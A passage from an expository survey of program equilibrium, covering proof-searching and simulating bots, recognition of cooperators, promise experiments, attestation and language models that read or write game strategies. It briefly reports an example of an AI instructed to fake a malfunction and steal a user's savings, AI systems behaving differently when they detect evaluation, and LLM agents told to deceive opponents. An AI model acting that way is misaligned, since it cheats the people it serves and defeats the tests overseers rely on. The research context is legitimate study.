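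Because DupocBot is never exploited and CupodBot never exploits anyone, it is natural to expect two DupocBots to defect against each other and two CupodBots to cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two DupocBots would do, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and DupocBot would defect.

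For large enough k, the truth is the reverse. Two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect. Let □ₖφ state that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues give, the bounded theorem concerns a proof system S. If S proves that

□ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for every k above some number,

then for every k above some threshold, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

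For two DupocBots, let φ(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes φ(k) true. This meets the theorem's condition, so for large k the proof exists and both bots cooperate. For two CupodBots, let φ(k) be "CupodBot(k) defects against its copy". A short enough proof of φ(k) would make CupodBot(k) defect, so the condition holds again, and for large k the proof exists and both bots defect.

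Such a proof can stay within the limit because a single argument of fixed length covers all large values of k. The proof therefore doesn't have to describe a search for a proof that describes another search, and so on. Applying the argument to a particular k only requires writing that number down, which takes roughly log k symbols. If the general argument took a million symbols, a limit of two million would leave plenty of room.

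Nobody knows how large k has to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and says that an explicit bound that grew slowly enough would turn the result "from a possibility theorem into a budget". While Levine was preparing the problem, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol checked it and found a gap in Critch's published proof. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version for their own proof system.

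Critch and colleagues show that programs can also cooperate when their choices are somewhat random. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.95, this bound is 0.9.

### What the result would mean for institutions

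Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could cooperate the way two DupocBots do. Suppose two firms inspect each other's rules, staff and internal culture, and each finds that the other will cooperate once it knows its partner will. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each firm reads the statement, concludes that the other will cooperate, and cooperates too.

The statement is true because both firms already have policies that respond to it. It is not a contract, and breaking it carries no penalty. This would be logical enforcement between organisations, but it requires each firm to know that the other's policies are what they appear to be and that the other will follow them, and such certainty is rare in human institutions.

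The result for CupodBot suggests that transparency can end cooperation. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then become more transparent to each other, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to consider first adopting policies that reward proof of cooperation, instead of ones that only punish proof of defection.

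### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, and if the symmetry were exact, they would take opposite actions. Since DupocBot is never exploited, it would have to be the one that defects. But exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not exchange them inside the system that checks its proofs. A proof about one action might therefore be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other, which could matter when proof length is strictly limited.

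Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols, counting every symbol equally. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

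CupodBot's code is DupocBot's with the two actions swapped. When they play each other, their searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and the two programs take opposite actions. DupocBot is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when k is large.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
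|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two programs do equally well against opponents that ignore what they read. DupocBot, the suspicious one, does better when the two play each other, and it also does better against a copy of itself than CupodBot does against its own copy. When the two play each other, CupodBot cooperates and gets −1 because it finds no proof in time that DupocBot will defect. DupocBot defects, even though CupodBot is going to cooperate, because it finds no proof of that cooperation in time.

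Such arguments are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long. Readers don't have to trust those models, because Lean checks the proofs, but they do have to accept that the underlying definitions are correct. The results are also specific to this proof system, which its designers chose to make symmetric in how it treats the actions.

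The same work corrected Critch and colleagues' claim that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". That statement is automatically true whenever DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves the statement, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so DIMCID defects against every program.

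A similar program, CIMCIC, works as its designers intended. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". Critch and colleagues show that for large k, two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other indefinitely, and that CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other.

### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program with itself. They determined the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search will fail.

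One of these is the pairing of DupocBot with CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with every program except CupodBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, and this requires proving that a search with the same limit k finds nothing.

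Such a proof is not always available. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, making the proof false. A sound system proves no falsehoods, so the search fails and the program defects. Any proof that the search fails and the program therefore defects must be longer than k symbols, because otherwise the search would have found it.

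No one knows how much longer. The difficulty is related to an open question about consistency. For any number n, the system can prove that none of its proofs of n symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. Logicians know that the shortest proof of this fact has at least about n^ε symbols for some positive ε, but they don't know whether one of about n symbols exists. If DupocBot could prove in time that CupodTrollBot cooperates, a proof of about n symbols would exist. Until someone answers the question, we don't know whether DupocBot cooperates or defects.

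PrudentBot faces the same difficulty once its search is limited. The original version uses PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The bounded version has to prove that DupocBot's search fails, in the same system and within the same limit. If the proof fits, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself. If not, it defects against both and gets 0, but still gets 3 from CooperateBot. Whether the proof fits is an open problem in logic, and the answer determines whether a program with a single limit can exploit unconditional cooperators and still cooperate with copies of itself.

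Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. They used eight programs, assumed that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit, and started from randomly chosen mixtures. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the open outcomes, 95.9% did. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. These results are some evidence about which of the many equilibria a population might reach, but they come from a small set of programs that the researchers selected.

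### The cost of finding a proof

Even if a short enough proof exists, a program may take too long to find it. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so finding a proof that fills a page would already take too long.

Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds regardless of the search order. If a programmer put the known proof of cooperation first, two DupocBots would find it in a fraction of a second. But that proof depends on the details of both programs, so a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent needs a more general method. Standard theorem-proving software uses rules of thumb to guide its search, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots using such software could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

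Opponents that are hard to analyse are a more serious obstacle. DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. This gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand, but some useful programs may be impossible to write that way. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

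## Conditional commitments by simulation

A program that cannot prove anything about its opponent's code may still be able to run that code and see what it does. Suppose the traveller in the desert is a program, and the driver has a copy of its code. She runs the copy on the situation in town and gives the lift only if the copy pays. If the code keeps the money with probability q, the traveller gets the lift with probability 1 − q and then earns 2(1 − q) + 3q on average. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − q)(2 + q), which is highest at q = 0, so the traveller does best by always paying.

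Simulation can fail when each party has to simulate the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player wants to cooperate only if the other does, so suppose each submits a program that runs the other player's program and copies its action. To find out what program B does, program A runs B with A's code as input. That run of B starts a new run of A, which starts another run of B, and so on. No run ever produces an action to copy, so neither program halts.

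### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra line of code. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against his own and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, each run has a chance e of ending the chain, so sooner or later one does. That run cooperates, the run above it copies the cooperation, and so on up to the two real programs. Both therefore always cooperate, however long the chain was. If L is the expected number of runs in a chain, counting the real program as the first, then

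L = 1 + (1 − e)L, so L = 1/e.

With e = 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average.

A player facing this program has to decide how often to cooperate. If her own program cooperates with probability p, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. With the standing payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so her payoff is

3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + p(2 − 3e).

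If e is below 2/3, her expected payoff rises with p, so she does best by always cooperating. If e were 0.8, she would get 2.4 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. The table gives the payoffs for e = 0.01.

| Opponent cooperates | Grounded FairBot cooperates | Opponent's payoff | Grounded FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 50% of the time | 50.5% | 1.015 | 0.995 |
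| 95% of the time | 95.05% | 1.9015 | 1.8995 |
| Always | 100% | 2 | 2 |

Unlike the original FairBot, the grounded FairBot can be exploited, but only slightly. A smaller e reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. The players don't have to use the same e. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states that two such programs are in equilibrium if both values of e are at most 2/3 and at least one is above zero.

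The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The one-off game has no last move, so the program copies a simulated one. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, provided they react only to the opponent's latest move. A strategy that defects forever once the opponent has defected needs a longer memory, which the program can supply only by running more simulations.

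### Three or more players

The obvious three-player version, which simulates both of the other players and cooperates if they both do, may run forever. Each run cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise starts two new runs, so if e is below one half, the runs multiply faster than they end. Let h be the probability that a run ever finishes. A run finishes if it cooperates outright or if both the runs it starts finish, so h = e + (1 − e)h². For e below one half, the relevant solution is h = e/(1 − e). With e = 0.01, the program has only about a 1% chance of ever choosing an action.

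Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one of the other players, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can punish any defection by defecting itself. It can fail if the punishment has to target the culprit, because a simulation in which player 2 defects doesn't show whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3.

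Their remedy is to make all the simulations stop together. Every program reads the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and acts at once if the first number is below e. Suppose e is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Since 0.62 is above 0.1, each program simulates all the players, itself included, on shortened sequences. The simulated programs that start from 0.04 act immediately, and those that start from 0.35 first look at what happened at 0.04. The real program then sees two rounds of simulated play and can respond to the whole history, including who defected first.

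The runs still multiply at each level, but most are duplicates. If a program stores and reuses each result, its average computing time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/e.

With shared random numbers, simulation can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce together, including by randomizing jointly, as long as each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff. These include nearly all the payoffs that comparing texts can sustain, and some that need a shared coin toss. Like text comparison, simulation does not determine which outcome the players should expect.

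The players must coordinate on the random numbers. If they use different values of e, their programs still halt, but the neat correspondence with a repeated game disappears. The programs must also punish anyone whose choice depends on private random numbers, since the others could not predict that choice.

Without a shared sequence, players cannot reach some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces, each of whom can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If pirate 1 defects, she gets 14, unless both others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If she cooperates, she gets 10 when nobody else defects and at most one pirate hires a lawyer.

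Suppose that she submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Each of the other two then sees her defect three times in four. But they use separate random numbers, so what one sees is independent of what the other sees and of what she really does. If they hire a lawyer whenever they see her defect, both do so with probability 9/16. Her average payoff is

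9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is better than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If they respond by defecting, she still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that more elaborate simulating programs cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates if they use the other programs only by running them and do not punish a player by failing to halt. Cooperation fails because the punishment works only if two players carry it out at once. If each player's action instead adds a separate amount to everybody's payoff, as in the standing example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs with private random numbers can sustain any outcome that the players can reach by choosing independently and that gives every player more than her minimax payoff.

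### Paying to simulate

The examples so far have assumed that simulation is free, apart from computing time. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

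Bobble then shows Alice some of the code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to simulate the system. Bobble cannot always be honest, because Alice would then save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, which would make cheating profitable again. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble cheats with probability 0.07. Blind trust is then worth 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 to Alice, and simulating is worth the same, 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000. She simulates five times in six, so cheating succeeds one time in six and earns Bobble $25,000 on average, as much as honesty.

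If the simulation cost half as much, Bobble would cheat half as often, but Alice would simulate just as often as before, because her rate depends on what keeps Bobble indifferent, which the cost does not affect. An equilibrium also remains in which Alice expects to be cheated and leaves without simulating, so the option to simulate makes trust possible but does not guarantee it.

Kovařík and colleagues generalise the example. Suppose both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to an action first. Then, except in certain games with ties, if the price of simulation is low enough, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. This covers cases like the traveller's, where the only obstacle is that one party cannot trust the other.

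Simulation can also destroy trust. In another example, two people can start a business that will earn each of them 100. One of them protects her share with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess would put him in prison, so he doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If he could cheaply simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

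Simulation may hurt the player who simulates, even if it is free and voluntary. In the game below, he chooses the row, she chooses the column, and his payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, she plays Left because it is better for her whichever row he chooses. He plays Down and gets 2. If she expects him to look, she can play Right, knowing he will see it and answer with Up. She then gets 2 instead of 1, and he gets 1 instead of 2. His ability to look lets her commit, as the bet did for Schelling's buyer. But in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the player who uses it.

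### Simulation compared with proof

An agent that simulates its opponent can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Suppose a grounded FairBot, S, meets the original FairBot, F, which cooperates if it can prove that S will. If F cooperates, S does too, either outright or by copying F. A proof that S cooperates would therefore make both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Oesterheld shows that PrudentBot can also cooperate with S after a small change. PrudentBot normally requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, but S cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so PrudentBot has to accept defection with probability 1 − e. These results assume an unlimited search for proofs.

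Simulation and proof search are hard to rank by how much computation they need. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objected that two grounded FairBots waste effort by going back and forth about 1/e times, whereas two proof-based programs need to find only one proof. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the repetition. Against an unfamiliar opponent, simulation may need less computation, because running a program is routine and a search for proofs can take exponentially long.

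Like proof, simulation tolerates differences in how code is written, but it also works on code that nobody understands. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that no general procedure can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and that other agents cannot interpret a neural network's parameters. Their agents therefore write policies as readable code, which language models interpret approximately. A grounded FairBot could instead run the network without interpreting it.

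Simulation works well with programs that act at random. The grounded FairBot doesn't need to estimate how often its opponent cooperates, because copying one simulated action makes it cooperate almost as often as its opponent does. A proof-based program has to prove a statement about probabilities and needs a threshold for how much cooperation is enough. Oesterheld makes such proofs manageable by treating a random program as a deterministic one that reads a string of random bits, which allows the possible opening bits to be handled case by case.

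Proof offers certainty in return, whereas a simulation shows only one sample of the opponent's behaviour. One sample was enough for the driver in the desert, but it isn't always enough. In a game from Cooper and colleagues, a sender can keep $3 or send it to a recipient, who receives double. A fair recipient returns $4 and keeps $2, and a greedy one keeps all $6. Suppose the sender runs the recipient's program once and sends the money only if it acts fairly. A recipient that is greedy a quarter of the time then averages 0.75 × $3 = $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. If the sender requires two fair runs, the same recipient averages about $1.69. The second run is practical because the recipient's program does not simulate anyone. If it simulated the sender in turn, the runs could multiply as they do with three players.

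Neither method lets a player easily find out whether her opponent would still cooperate if she defected, which may be what she most wants to know. Like the original FairBot, the grounded one cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would do better by defecting. A proof-based program can at least search for a proof that its opponent would cooperate even if the program itself defected, but such proofs are difficult because they involve showing that another search fails. Filan noted that with simulation it isn't even clear what to run, because the opponent's program takes a program as input, not an action.

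Oesterheld is not convinced that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. A player might toss a coin to decide whether to submit CooperateBot or a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who defects against CooperateBot then gains 1 if the player submits CooperateBot but loses at least 2 if the player submits the other program. Filan replied that most things a program will meet were not designed with such a scheme in mind, and that people in real tournaments do submit bad programs. Oesterheld accepted this for tournaments, where he guessed that about 30% of entries do nothing useful.

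## How the other party can tell that a commitment will hold

FairBot receives the exact code its opponent is about to run, but the driver in the desert can judge a stranger only by their face, which she may misread. The value of being reliable therefore depends on how well other people can recognise reliability and how easily unreliable people can imitate it.

### How accurate recognition has to be

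Gauthier turned this into a condition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his model, people meet at random and play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Some are conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with people they take to be conditional cooperators too. The rest are plain maximisers, who always defect. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the chance that a conditional cooperator who meets a plain maximiser mistakes him for a conditional cooperator, and so cooperates while he defects. In all other meetings both players defect.

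With the payoffs used earlier, a conditional cooperator meets another with probability r and then gets 2 with probability p. She meets a plain maximiser with probability 1 − r and then loses 1 with probability q. A plain maximiser gets 3 when he exploits somebody and 0 otherwise. Their average payoffs are

conditional cooperator: 2rp − (1 − r)q

plain maximiser: 3rq.

The conditional cooperator does better if 2rp − (1 − r)q > 3rq. Dividing by 2rq gives

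p/q > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − r)/r.

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 51 |

Suppose conditional cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and mistake a plain maximiser for a cooperator 30% of the time, so that p/q is about 2.7. If cooperators make up half the population, their average payoff is 0.65 and the maximisers' is 0.45, but if they make up a fifth, the averages are 0.08 and 0.18. The two kinds do equally well when cooperators are 30% of the population.

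If p/q is 1.5 or less, plain maximisers do better however rare they are. A small group of cooperators needs almost perfect recognition to survive among strangers, though its members can do better by dealing mostly with each other, which raises r.

Gauthier thought people were "translucent", neither fully transparent nor opaque, and argued that it is rational to become a conditional cooperator if people can recognise each other's dispositions well enough. But he was comparing dispositions, not individual choices. A player whose partner has already recognised her as a cooperator would still gain by defecting, just as Parfit's traveller, once driven to town, would gain by not paying the driver. A maximiser who looks like a cooperator does best of all, and if maximisers learn to look like cooperators, they will exploit cooperators more often.

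### Predicting people after a conversation

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, measured how well strangers can predict whether others will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money with each of the other two, choosing in private, and predicted what both would do. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. Random guesses of defection would have been right 26% of the time.

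These figures imply that participants expected cooperation from about 89% of the people who cooperated, but also from about 60% of those who defected. In Gauthier's terms, p is then at most 0.89 and q is about 0.60, so p/q is at most about 1.5. With 74% cooperators and the payoffs used here, p/q would have to exceed 1.68 for conditional cooperators to do better than plain maximisers. The participants clearly learned something from the conversation, but their predictions were not accurate enough to reach that threshold. People who have known each other for years presumably predict each other's choices more accurately.

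Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We Can See Inside*, repeated the main features of this design and again found that people predicted each other's choices better than chance after a short meeting. Beating chance is a much lower standard than Gauthier's condition.

### Promises that nobody enforces

In Parfit's story, a promise adds nothing because the driver can already tell what the traveller will do. Among ordinary people, promises seem to change behaviour even when nobody can enforce them or find out who broke them.

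In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) gave pairs of anonymous participants a version of the driver's problem. Player A could stay out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and gave A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. An A who ended up with nothing could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or had rolled and got an unlucky number, so B had no reputation to protect.

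Without communication, 56% of A players trusted and 44% of B players chose to roll. When B could first send A a nonbinding written message, these figures rose to 74% and 67%. A's average return from trusting is $10 times the chance that B rolls, so the messages raised it from about $4.40, slightly less than A would get by not trusting, to about $6.70, which is more.

Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. A promise leads A to expect more, and B dislikes disappointing an expectation he knows about. Vanberg (*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, 2008) tested this against the simpler idea that people dislike breaking their own word. After pairs had exchanged messages, he gave new partners to some of the players who would make the decision, without telling the partners. These deciders could see whether their new partner had received a promise from somebody else. Deciders who had made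 a promise to their present partner rolled 73% of the time, but those whose partner had received someone else's promise rolled only 54%. Both kinds of partner had similar expectations, so expectations alone could not explain the difference.

Later evidence suggests that expectations still matter to some extent. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) used factors outside the promisor's control to vary how much the recipient of a promise could expect. People were more likely to keep a promise when they thought the recipient was counting on it.

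On either explanation, breaking the promise would make the player feel bad, so if he keeps it, he may be doing what he prefers. The experiments therefore show that an unenforced promise can be good evidence of what someone will do, though not that people carry out a commitment against all their present reasons, as resolute choice requires. The evidence is also far from conclusive, since a third of the B players in the message condition chose not to roll.

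### Changes that the other party cannot see

Recognizing a commitment depends on a link between what someone does and what others can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens to commitments between programs when that link is missing. In their model, a program may receive only a signal, such as the results of some tests or the name of the company that built its opponent, instead of the opponent's code.

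Let τ(π) be the signal that the other player's program receives when a player submits program π. She has undetectable deviations if, for every program π she might submit, every signal μ her own program might receive and every action x, there is a program ρ such that

- τ(ρ) = τ(π), so the other side cannot tell ρ from π, and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

She can always switch to any action without the other program detecting the change. If both players can do this, and each submits a single program rather than choosing randomly among several, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

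Two programs cannot cooperate in equilibrium if one player could replace hers with a program that defects but looks the same to the other program. The other program would receive the same signal as before and still cooperate, so the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2. The same argument rules out every outcome in which a player could gain by changing her action alone. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, whatever the programs can learn about each other.

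Parfit's traveller can't hide a plan to break his promise, because he blushes when he lies. If every traveller could control his face, the driver couldn't tell those who would pay from those who wouldn't, and she would have no reason to stop for either.

Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player's opponent sees only how her program behaves on certain test inputs, she can change how it behaves on all the others. Testing can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction. They connect this problem with AI systems that may notice when someone is evaluating them.

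The theorem assumes that any program can be changed to take any action without the other party noticing. If only some changes go unnoticed, whether cooperation survives depends on the details of the signal.

### The code a player shows and the code it runs

The program games described earlier assume that players run the code they show. But a player could show PrudentBot and run DefectBot. The other player would see the same text either way, so the deviation is undetectable. If both players can do this, mutual defection is the only outcome the theorem allows. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) also lists modifying code after inspection among the difficulties with commitments by program.

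One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the owner of the computer. It uses remote attestation to give outsiders cryptographic evidence that a particular program is running inside. The other player inspects a program, computes a short fingerprint of its code, and checks that the hardware reports the same fingerprint. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection reduced the performance of language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%.

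Attestation relies on a physical safeguard, a chip that prevents the player from changing the code he displayed. The other player has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have broken the security of such chips by observing how long memory operations take, which parts of memory a program uses, and what the processor computes ahead of time. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key this way could falsely attest that a program was running.

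In any program game, cooperation depends on how the programs respond to each other. Those responses can't support cooperation unless each player has reason to believe that the code shown is the code that will run.

Attestation also covers only what happens inside the protected environment. If the traveller's program outputs "pay" but the traveller controls the bank account, he can ignore the output. To prevent this, the environment would also have to hold the key to the account.

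Schlegel and Sun apply the idea to the commitment to forget, which people cannot prove they have kept. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but after seeing it he no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which can prevent a sale that both sides want. The seller can safely show the secret to the buyer's AI agent if the agent inspects it in an environment that erases everything unless the sale goes through. An ordinary program that was supposed to erase everything could still keep a hidden copy.

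### Language models that read strategies

A player that knows which program will run still has to work out what the program will do. It can use proof or simulation, and a language model can also read the code much as a programmer would. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well this works.

Researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the strategies to get the correct answers. To keep models from relying on names such as "Tit for Tat", they removed the comments and masked the class names. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

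| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, asked to reason step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, asked to reason step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, asked for the answer only** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Removing the names made little difference to the better models, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. All the models did worse on strategies that act partly at random.

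If a reader with 88% accuracy misjudged 12% of the cooperative programs and 12% of the others, two cooperative programs would recognise each other with probability 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, and q would be 0.12. The ratio of the first probability to the second would be about 6.5, which under Gauthier's condition is enough for conditional cooperators to do better even if they made up only a tenth of the population. But the reported accuracy does not separate the two kinds of error. The task also involved one very simple opponent, and the people who wrote the strategies were not trying to mislead a reader.

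### Language models that write programs against each other

In a second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played against each other and could read each other's code. Each match had ten stages. In each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game, and the agents could then study the results and the opponent's last program before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

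The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 if the other player takes it. Each pairing of agents played ten matches.

The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. They and the payoff maximisers took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. By its classification, the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, while the deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

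The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. This makes the experiment weak evidence for commitment through code. Over ten rounds, even players who can't read each other's code can reward and punish each other, and the agents seem to have relied increasingly on that.

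Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced everyone else. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Lin and colleagues independently had the same idea and turned it into a training method. A language model repeatedly rewrites one player's program in response to the other's code, using the payoffs and software test results as feedback. They report success in coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together, but players in such settings have much less reason to mislead anyone about their code than players in a Prisoner's Dilemma do.

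### How much transparency cooperation needs

Most real players know something about each other but cannot read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this partial transparency with the same eight programs they had used for full transparency. The programs include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and several that simulate their opponent playing against a simple third program. Another, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

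Each program receives a probability for each of the eight candidates and works out which of them it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the probabilities of those candidates add up to at least a fixed level, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Suppose DupocBot is given a probability of 0.5 that its opponent is another DupocBot, 0.3 that it is the unconditional cooperator and 0.2 that it is the unconditional defector. DupocBot would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 0.8, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but defects if its caution is 0.9.

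Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. If B is the opponent's program and S the signal,

t = [H(B) − H(B | S)] / H(B),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means that the signal supplies 1.44 of them on average. Duclaux and colleagues used signals that confuse programs with similar behaviour and, separately, signals that confuse programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

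| Caution | Signal about behaviour | Signal about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and a signal about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, apart from a few narrow ranges in which they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time. Programs with a caution of 1 need certainty, so they cooperate only if the signal identifies the opponent exactly.

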